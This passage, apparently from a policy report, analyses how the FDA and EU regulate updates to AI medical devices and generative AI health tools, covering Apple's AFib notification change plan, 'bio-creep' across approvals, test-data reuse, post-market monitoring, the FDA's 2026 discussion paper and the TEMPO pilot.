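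If Apple made the confirmation cycle stricter by requiring seven of eight recordings to be irregular, false alerts would become rarer and positive predictive value would rise, but the chance of detecting continuous AFib would fall to about 85%. The stricter version would still pass on positive predictive value, which is the only measure the public table lists for changes to the cycle. The full protocol may contain other checks.

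The plan does improve on the evidence from 2018, when only seven participants in Apple's sub-study were Black. Each new test dataset must meet minimum requirements, based on the US population, for age, sex, race and skin tone. Apple must also publish updated instructions that summarize what changed and how well the new algorithm performs.

The plan specifies sample sizes and acceptance criteria, but the public summary doesn't give the numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much worse than version 2.0 an update may be. It is also hard to tell from federal records whether Apple has used the plan, because the device registry lists the feature only as "Version 2.x" (AccessGUDID's *Irregular Rhythm Notification feature 2.0*), a label that could cover many updates. Users have to look for changes in Apple's instructions.

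### How small losses add up

Almost any test of an update has to allow for a small loss, because two versions will rarely score the same. Suppose a heartbeat feature detects 90% of AFib cases, and an update passes if its detection rate is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. The first update could detect 89%, the second 88%, and the tenth 80%. Every update would have passed, but the feature would miss twice as many cases as the original version.

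If the maker instead compares every update with the original, no update may detect less than 89%, so the total permitted loss is one point however many updates there are.

Feng and colleagues call this gradual loss "bio-creep", a term from drug research, where a series of new drugs can each be slightly worse than the last. They simulated a company that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic model. An update was acceptable if it was better on sensitivity or specificity and no more than five points worse on the other. In one simulation, the proposed updates got slightly worse overall each time. In another, they improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. The final sensitivity depended heavily on what the company had to compare each update with:

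| Approval policy | Updates steadily decline | Updates improve, then rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the previous version let sensitivity fall by about seven points over roughly nine updates. Specificity fell by a similar amount, so users got more false alarms as well as more missed cases.

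Comparing only with the original prevented most of that loss, but once updates had raised the model's sensitivity well above its starting point, later ones could give up much of the gain and still pass. Comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations because a new version also had to be acceptable next to the best earlier one. Unlike the two simpler comparisons, this policy also set a limit on the expected number of bad approvals.

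Under its plan, Apple compares updates with version 2.0. This protects well against steady decline, though as far as the public file shows, it would not stop Apple from losing improvements made after 2.0. An authorized plan can protect against decline better than separate 510(k)s, because each new clearance can create a new baseline. Apple compared version 2.0 with the 2018 feature, for example, and could compare a future version 3.0 with version 2.0.

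### Sampling error and reused test data

These examples assume the maker knows a model's sensitivity exactly, but in practice the maker has to estimate it from a limited number of people. Apple's 2021 study estimated a sensitivity of 88.6% from 140 people with AFib, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 93%. A study of that size can't reliably detect a drop of one percentage point.

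Showing that an updated version detects AFib about as well as the old one would take a very large study. Suppose both versions detect 90% of AFib, and the maker wants an 80% chance of showing that the new one is no more than one percentage point worse. If it tests each version on a different group, it needs about 14,000 people with AFib in each. Running both versions on the same recordings reduces that number, because the two will agree about most people. If they disagree about 4% of people, about 3,100 would be enough. That is still more than 20 times the number in Apple's study, so a maker will probably ask the FDA to accept a larger margin.

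Repeated testing adds another source of error. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing an update that is just bad enough that it should fail. If the company tests ten such updates, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Comparing each update with the original model doesn't remove this risk.

Makers will want to reuse test data because collecting it is expensive. Otherwise, Apple would have to recruit people with AFib and have them wear ECG patches for every update. But if its engineers tried ten equally good models on the same 140 people and chose the one with the highest score, that score would probably be inflated by luck. If the ten scores varied independently, the chosen model would appear about four percentage points more sensitive than it really was. The error would be smaller if the models made similar mistakes.

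Apple sensibly divided its development data for version 2.0 into four sets. It checked the model against one set at regular intervals and kept another aside for a final check after the model was locked. The 2023 plan includes rules on setting data aside and reusing it, but the summary doesn't list them.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has several FDA co-authors, looks for a way to reuse test data safely. In its procedure, the company learns only whether each update passed. The company can still design the next update differently depending on that result, so over ten updates there are 1,023 different tests it might end up running. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error rate among all of them, which leaves about 0.005% for each test and makes the tests so strict that very few good updates would pass.

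The paper proposes less wasteful corrections. When an update passes, the procedure transfers its share of the permitted error to later tests. It can also account for the fact that successive versions tend to be similar. In the paper's experiments, these methods limited bad approvals and accepted substantially more good updates than earlier methods did.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that some methods for preventing bio-creep guarantee their error rates only if the patient population does not change. In the most difficult simulation by Feng and colleagues, shifting conditions made bad updates look good at times. Even the policy that compared each update with every earlier version ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a model that never changed.

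### Monitoring, recalls and injury reports

Since testing before release can't rule out a later decline, makers also need to monitor how their devices perform in use. They can easily track figures such as how many recordings are too poor to analyze or how many users get an alert, but these are hard to interpret. If the share of users who get an alert rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, the cause might be older customers, a faulty sensor or better detection of AFib.

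To find out whether alerts are still correct, the maker needs to know who has the disease. For the heartbeat feature, this means giving some users an ECG. For other products, the answer takes much longer. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developer checked results against the diagnoses patients received over the next 30 months. The test can also affect those diagnoses, because a positive result prompts doctors to look harder for cancer.

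The FDA has not settled on a method for measuring how AI devices perform in real use. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to do this, including how to detect and respond to a decline in performance.

The FDA's public database now has a field that shows whether a cleared device has an authorized change plan. Apple's AFib History, for example, is marked "No" (FDA). Researchers can use this field to count the plans, but the evidence of how well makers follow them is mostly in company records.

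*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by late 2024. Sixty of them were linked to a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorization. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. The early timing suggests that many faults were present from the start and that review missed them.

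Only about 6% of the devices have had a recall, but this is weak evidence that the other 94% still work as well as they did when the FDA reviewed them. Companies recall products after someone notices a fault. People notice when software crashes or gives absurd measurements, but a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% produces no error message. The additional patients whose disease the software misses usually don't know that an earlier version would have found it.

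In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the FDA's reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths involving AI devices authorized from 2010 to 2023. They concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the devices' safety. A model that has become slightly less accurate for one group of patients doesn't fit any of these categories well, and a single report couldn't reveal the pattern.

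### Updates to wellness products

The maker of a Class II device has a reviewed version to compare new versions against and must document its changes. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce these review and documentation requirements for products covered by its wellness policy. A company can retrain its recovery score every week without testing the new version against the old one or telling anyone that it changed. If a user's average score falls from 70 to 60, the user can't tell whether their health or the algorithm changed.

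The condition that values be validated doesn't clearly solve this problem. A company might validate a blood pressure estimate in January and retrain the model in March. The January study would then describe a model that customers no longer use. The FDA never defined "validated", so it is unclear how much of the study the company has to repeat. Other companies also lack a closeout letter like WHOOP's, which at least ties the FDA's decision to one version.

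An update can also accidentally turn a wellness feature into a medical device. Suppose a company trains its recovery score to predict which users will report feeling ill the next day. Retraining on more data might make irregular pulses the model's best predictor, so that the score falls mainly when a user's heart rhythm resembles AFib. The company would then have built the disguised AFib detector described earlier. Neither the FDA nor customers would see that the design had changed, and even the company might not notice unless it checked what was causing the score to fall.

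The output of a generative AI app can make the app a medical device. The FDA gives the example of an app that summarizes published research on interactions between herbs and drugs. The agency doesn't enforce device rules against a conventional version of this app, but a generative version might direct a patient to a different combination of herb and drug, which is a device function. An update from the model's supplier could make such answers more common even if the app's maker changed nothing.

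Wellness companies can reply that they also use frequent updates to fix mistakes. If a company finds that its blood pressure estimates are six points too low, its customers are better off with a correction tomorrow than after a review. The FDA took 87 days to clear Apple's change plan, although the software had not changed. At that pace, ten successive updates would take more than two years, and a company facing that delay might leave small faults unfixed.

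The simulations by Feng and colleagues support part of this reply. In one of them, the company retrained its model as more patient data came in, and the updates were mostly real improvements. A model that never changed had a sensitivity of 57%. Approving every update immediately produced an average sensitivity of 92% over the whole period. The average was 83% under the policy of comparing each update with every earlier version, because patients had to wait longer for better models.

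But approving every update worked well only because the updates were good. When the quality of the updates rose and fell, the same policy ended with a sensitivity of 71%, about nine points below the more careful policies. Feng and colleagues also note that companies have sometimes changed medical products for commercial reasons, such as making them harder to compare with competitors' products. They suggest letting makers release updates under automatic rules, with a full expert review every couple of years.

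Companies' need to update models quickly is a good argument against requiring a new 510(k) for every update, but a much weaker one against requiring them to keep the old version, run both versions on the same test data and record the result. A company that can retrain a model every week can usually run this comparison too, and without the old version it may have trouble telling whether its latest fix worked.

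## Other ways to decide which AI needs review

Comparing a new version of a model with the old one is only useful if someone has decided what to test. The FDA decided this for heartbeat notifications in 2018, but it is still seeking public input on chatbots and other generative AI. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, dated August 18, 2026, contains 26 questions for the public about how to rank the risks of these devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

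The discussion paper has no legal force. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. The agency also leaves open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy could be months or years away. After its 2019 discussion paper on machine-learning models, the agency made policy one product at a time for years, authorizing the first predetermined change control plans in 2020.

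### Ranking functions by what they do

The wellness test depends mostly on what a maker claims. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper that instead ranks each device function on two axes.

One axis is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level, it gives information without pointing to a course of action, like a cardiovascular risk score. At the second level, the information directs action, such as a clear push to seek emergency care. At the third, the software takes action while a clinician supervises, and at the highest it acts without supervision. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

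The FDA's examples show how the axes combine. Advice to put hydrocortisone cream on poison ivy is low-risk. Advice on whether chest pain needs the emergency department or on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin is high-risk, even though the software only supplies information. Autonomy alone doesn't put a function at the top. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that, after a stroke, starts the orders by itself for a clot-dissolving drug, which can cause fatal bleeding.

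*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the scheme to ISO 14971, the international standard device makers already use to manage risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The less a human supervises the software, the more likely a mistake is to reach the patient.

Several details in the paper would close gaps in the wellness test. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. Functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for clinicians, because patients usually can't check the output. Reviewers would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do, as in the case of the woman who began by asking about sleep and ended by asking about chest pain.

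The FDA would count both missed illnesses and false alarms as errors. A chatbot that sends everyone with chest pain to the emergency department never misses a heart attack, but it costs patients money and fills hospitals with people who don't need to be there.

Covington points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain how positions on the two axes correspond to Classes I, II and III, how much evidence each position would require or, most importantly, which generative AI functions are devices. The axes rank only devices, so a company would still have to ask first whether its product's intended use makes it a device. If OpenAI's disclaimer and the chatbot's general purpose keep ChatGPT outside the device definition, the axes won't rank its advice on chest pain, however dangerous that advice is.

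### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything a patient might type. The FDA points out that examiners can't test doctors on every patient they might meet, either. Medical boards examine a sample of a doctor's knowledge and judgment, and the doctor then practices under supervision before working alone. The agency is considering a similar "competency-based approach" for generative AI. It would begin with large numbers of automated tests that involve no patients, which the agency calls benchmarking.

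The paper lists ten elements to test, and the selection would depend on the device's purpose and risk. Innolitics gives them in four groups:

| Group | What testers would measure |
|---|---|
| Safety (three elements) | Recognition of emergencies; staying within the intended purpose when users try to manipulate the software; handling of uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency (four) | Medical knowledge; gathering of information, including follow-up questions; calculations such as doses; communication |
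| Generalizability (two) | Consistency when users repeat or reword a question; performance across demographic groups, dialects and literacy levels |
| Agentic conduct (one) | Planning, detection of errors in other software tools, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

This list suits chatbots much better than the single accuracy figure that was enough for a heartbeat notification. It includes resistance to "over-reassurance", the failure the Mount Sinai researchers found when relatives played down a patient's symptoms. Refusing too often also counts as a failure, so a company couldn't pass by building a chatbot that never discusses chest pain.

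Testers would have to evaluate the finished product as users will get it, not just the foundation model. A company couldn't rely on the high medical exam score of its supplier's model if its own instructions or search tools had made the answers worse.

The graders would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA allows for the possibility of using a language model as a grader, subject to the same rule. This would make testing far cheaper, since clinicians could check a sample of the grades instead of reading every answer. But two companies' models may have been trained on much of the same text, so an independent grader could still miss the other model's mistakes. Comparing its grades with those of human experts on the same answers would show how often it does.

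The FDA acknowledges that public tests have other weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions during training, or the test may have become so easy that every model scores near the top. The questions may also differ from what real patients ask. Keeping the questions secret would prevent models from seeing them during training, but someone would have to write, protect and regularly replace them.

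Because a good test score may not carry over to real use, the FDA would add "clinical confirmation". It lists five methods, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

1. The maker runs the device on data from past patients.
2. In a "shadow deployment", the device runs alongside real care, but its outputs stay hidden from the people providing that care.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
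4. Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. The maker follows patients forward in time in a prospective study, which may be a randomized trial.

The FDA says it "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". The other methods may be enough for a product that advises doctors, but they are weaker for one that advises the public. In the British experiment by Bean and colleagues, people using the models did much worse at naming a relevant condition than the models did alone. Old records and shadow deployments would not reveal this gap, because nobody acts on the advice in either case. Actors follow a script, so they may supply details that real users leave out. Only a prospective study directly measures what ordinary people do after reading the answer.

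The FDA also has to decide how good a device's answers must be when a question has no single right answer. It suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". The panel is the stricter standard, but the median clinician is closer to what patients would otherwise get if they could see a clinician that day.

Lenz thinks the agency skipped an earlier step. A device maker normally writes down what its product must do and derives the pass mark from those requirements. The FDA doesn't explain how to write these requirements for a product whose outputs vary and which may be adjusted continually. Lenz also notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and doubts that the new names make anything clearer.

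### Files on foundation models

The FDA proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to help companies that build medical apps on another firm's model. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, its safeguards and its results for different groups of people. With the developer's permission, the app's maker could refer to the file in its own submission without seeing the trade secrets in it.

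The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the app's maker would still have to prove the app is safe and effective. Its most useful item may be a commitment to warn customers before an update, so they can rerun their tests first.

The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Medical apps are probably a small part of their business, and preparing a file takes work and may create legal risk. Innolitics hopes that developers will use the files to compete for health care customers. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models since August 2025 to give companies that build on their models information about the models' capabilities and limits.

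### What the comments disagreed about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice on nearly every part of the approach, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model developers and health systems, supports ranking risk on two axes but objects to several ways the FDA might use the ranking.

The Chamber's main concern is that the grid could become an unofficial classification system. The statute already determines a device's class, whether an equivalent product exists, and which route the maker must take to market. The Chamber wants the FDA to use the grid only to decide how a company should manage risk and how much evidence it needs. This is a sound legal point, since Congress wrote the three classes into law and the FDA can't replace them with a grid. But this limit would make little practical difference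 to a company if the amount of evidence it needed still depended on the grid.

The Chamber also finds the line between giving information and directing action unclear. It warns that if a small difference in wording led to a big difference in requirements, companies would design products around the line instead of the risk. That fairly describes what has happened with wellness products. The Chamber asks for objective criteria, worked examples from different fields of medicine, and requirements that rise gradually.

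The Chamber disagrees with the FDA about functions used by patients. It argues that a function isn't riskier simply because a patient uses it, and that the risk depends on whether anything protects the patient before the output affects a decision. An app that collects questions for the next appointment is much safer than one that tells its user to change a dose tonight. This is true, but the argument applies mostly to the first kind of app. Someone deciding alone whether chest pain can wait until morning has no clinician to provide that protection.

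Finally, the Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies general, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The FDA's ten elements already include both, so the practical difference may be small. But the Chamber's wording is safer, because a company could otherwise advertise that the FDA had found its chatbot "competent" when the agency had tested it for only one purpose.

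Clinicians' groups focused on who should be responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want technology companies to answer for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Hospitals have a practical reason to agree. The FDA has authorized more than 1,240 AI devices, according to an American Hospital Association comment quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, and a small hospital could hardly test even the few dozen it might use. But a maker often can't see what happened to a patient after its software gave advice, so it would need the hospital's records to do what clinicians want.

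MedTech Dive reports that in an earlier consultation in 2025 on monitoring AI devices in use, patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. AdvaMed, the device industry's main lobby group, has shared the companies' view since at least the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024. The American College of Radiology responded then that the FDA needed to update its routes to market, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

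Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. U.S. states license doctors, and under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the FDA may not interfere with the practice of medicine. An agency that examines software for clinical competence, supervises it and re-examines it every year is doing something very like licensing.

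The objection is weaker for testing before sale. The FDA has long reviewed software that interprets ECGs, which is also a doctor's task, and the ordinary purpose of device review is to test whether a product performs as intended. Lenz concludes that the premarket ideas appear to fit existing processes but that the ideas for monitoring after sale may need new authority. The FDA's boldest suggestion depends on that monitoring.

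### Less evidence before sale, more after it

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it closely after release. The paper describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the original tests at intervals, having independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watching for gradual changes in inputs and performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

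Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance, has lobbied since 2024 for relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of people, months before launch, and that the company has to pay for the study before earning any revenue. Monitoring covers the versions and patients the product actually has, and it can find failures nobody thought to test for. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its argument is strong for software that changes often.

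How well monitoring works depends on how common the danger is. Suppose a hypothetical triage chatbot handles a million conversations a week, and one in a thousand involves an emergency. The maker believes the chatbot wrongly reassures 2% of people in an emergency, but in this invented example the true rate is 5%. Each week the chatbot therefore reassures 50 people who needed urgent care, 30 more than the maker expects.

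Reviewers would need to see roughly 200 emergencies to have a good chance of telling 5% from 2%. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a week, they would see about one emergency in each batch, so reaching 200 would take almost four years. During that time, about 6,000 more people than expected would get false reassurance.

A better method is to have software pick out conversations that look like emergencies. If one in five of those is real, 1,000 conversations would contain 200 emergencies, and the reviewers could finish in a week. But the software may miss the same unusual descriptions of a heart attack that the chatbot missed, which would make the chatbot seem safer than it is. The reviewers would also need medical records to learn what happened to the patient, since they see only the conversation.

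Before sale, by contrast, the maker can write 200 emergency scenarios and run them in an afternoon. The scenarios won't capture every way real patients describe their symptoms, but they can expose a failure as large as this one without putting anyone at risk. It makes little sense to replace a quick test for a common and deadly error with monitoring that may take years to find it.

The trade is much more attractive when harm develops slowly and someone can measure it. If an app is meant to help people with high blood pressure change their habits, cuff readings will show within weeks whether it works, and patients who don't benefit can try something else. Requiring a large study before sale would delay the app without preventing much harm.

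The trade also works only if the FDA can enforce the requirements that apply after sale. A company already selling its product widely has less reason to look hard for faults than one that still needs permission to sell. Existing law lets the FDA order studies after sale for some Class II and Class III devices whose failure could have serious health consequences, but a duty to monitor every generative AI device would go further. Device companies opposed universal monitoring requirements in 2025. If the FDA relaxed its requirements before sale and the industry then blocked those after sale, patients would have less protection at both stages.

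The FDA had already suggested in guidance on benefits and risks that data collected after sale could answer remaining questions about a device's effectiveness. Lenz writes that in practice the agency has been reluctant to make the trade.

### TEMPO, a trial of the trade

The FDA is now trying something similar on a limited scale. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot for selected digital health devices. A company accepted into the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization. In return, the company must collect data on how the device performs in real use and report them to the agency.

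Companies in the TEMPO pilot supply their devices for care under ACCESS, a ten-year payment experiment that began in July 2026 within Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 or over. ACCESS covers four groups of chronic conditions: early risks to the heart, kidneys and metabolism, such as high blood pressure; established disease of the same kind, such as diabetes; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression and anxiety. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each group.

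Medicare pays ACCESS providers regularly for managing a patient's condition, rather than for each visit, and they earn the full amount only if enough of their patients reach measurable goals, such as lower blood pressure. A device that does nothing would therefore lose the provider money, which gives providers a reason to stop using it that doesn't depend on the FDA. Each provider must also have a physician responsible for the quality of care, whereas nobody has a comparable role when a person consults ChatGPT at home.

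In September 2026 the FDA admitted products built on generative AI to the pilot. It was still collecting comments on how to regulate such products, so it will gain experience from the pilot before it has a policy. Admission doesn't authorize these products, which legally depend on enforcement discretion, as WHOOP's blood pressure feature does. Unlike WHOOP, however, their makers have a duty to report data.

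TEMPO is a sensible place to try the trade, because chronic conditions change slowly and clinicians already measure many of the results. It will provide much weaker evidence on rare emergencies. A group's average blood pressure can fall while a few members get dangerous advice, and payments based on the average won't reflect that. Providers also choose which patients to enroll, and those who agree to use an app may be healthier or more motivated than those who don't. Without a comparison group of similar patients who don't use the device, the FDA may struggle to tell how much of any improvement came from the device.

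### The European route

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. Its preamble excludes general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and well-being. The regulation defines a product's intended purpose by the label, instructions, promotional material and the maker's own clinical evaluation. Unlike the American rule, it doesn't list design as separate evidence, so European makers may have even more control over whether their software counts as a device.

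Once software is a device, Europe is stricter. Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class of software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, based on the harm those decisions could cause:

| Possible result of the decision | European class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III |
| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

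Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in Class I. These classes don't correspond exactly to the American ones. Makers of software in Class IIa or higher must get a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a European government has designated to assess devices. Makers of most Class I software certify it themselves.

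Rule 11 resembles the FDA's consequence axis but has no separate axis for independence. An app that gives a doctor a risk estimate and one that tells a patient what to do can fall into the same class if the resulting decision could do the same harm.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for makers of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must be assessed by a notified body. This includes most medical AI in Class IIa or above. The maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be appropriately accurate and secure. Like the FDA, the EU lets a maker describe future changes to a learning system at its first assessment, and changes within that description don't require a new assessment.

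These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the date for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, it moved the date from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The triage entry was probably written for hospitals and emergency services, and it is unclear whether it would cover a consumer chatbot that advises on chest pain.

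In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed easing the rules, through a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would place more software in lower classes and stop the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. The Commission argues that makers shouldn't have to satisfy two overlapping laws. The requirements companies are preparing to meet in 2028 may therefore change again before they take effect.

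### Three products under three schemes

These rules treat the heartbeat notification, the blood pressure estimate and the chatbot's advice on chest pain very differently. In the table, "inferred" marks a placement that follows from the text of the rules but that no regulator has announced.

| Product | US wellness test | FDA's two axes | European rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat notification | Fails; Class II device with premarket review | Directs action; serious consequences (inferred) | Class IIa or higher; high-risk AI if it uses a learned model (inferred) |
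| Daily blood pressure estimate with no medical claim | Passes if the maker has validated the values | Non-directive; moderate to serious consequences (inferred) | Not a device if sold for lifestyle; Class IIa if sold for medical monitoring (inferred) |
| Chatbot advising on chest pain | Fails; probably a device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules (inferred) | Directs action; high risk (the FDA's own example) | Class III if sold for this purpose; not a device if sold as a general assistant (inferred) |

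The FDA wrote the two axes for generative AI, so placing the heartbeat notification and the blood pressure estimate on them also requires assuming that the agency would extend them to other software.

The wellness test costs companies the least, but it misses much of the harm from wrong information, such as a falsely normal blood pressure estimate.

The two axes rate the chatbot as high risk, as most doctors would. Applying them would cost much more, because a company would need tests for each important function, independent graders and continuing checks after release, and it could spend months arguing with the FDA about whether an output directs action. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. The FDA could reduce the cost for everyone by creating good shared tests.

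The scheme might still rate the blood pressure estimate too low, since a bare number comes with no instruction to act. It also assumes that the danger comes from an output. The heartbeat feature's most dangerous failure is to show nothing to someone with AFib, so reviewers would have to count showing nothing as an output too.

The European rules impose the heaviest burden on software that qualifies as a device. Even a modest diagnostic app needs a notified body's certificate, and the AI Act will add more documentation unless lawmakers change it first. A startup that openly sells a triage chatbot could face Class III, the most demanding class, while a general assistant with a disclaimer can give the same chest pain advice without any device review. Europe requires the assistant to tell people they are talking to an AI, but this doesn't help them judge whether its medical advice is right.

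The two-axis scheme would produce the same result if the FDA kept general assistants outside the device definition. To avoid that, the agency would have to treat some assistants as devices based on their design and what their makers know about how people use them. The American rule on intended use already allows this, so the FDA wouldn't need a new law, though it would probably have to defend the decision in court.
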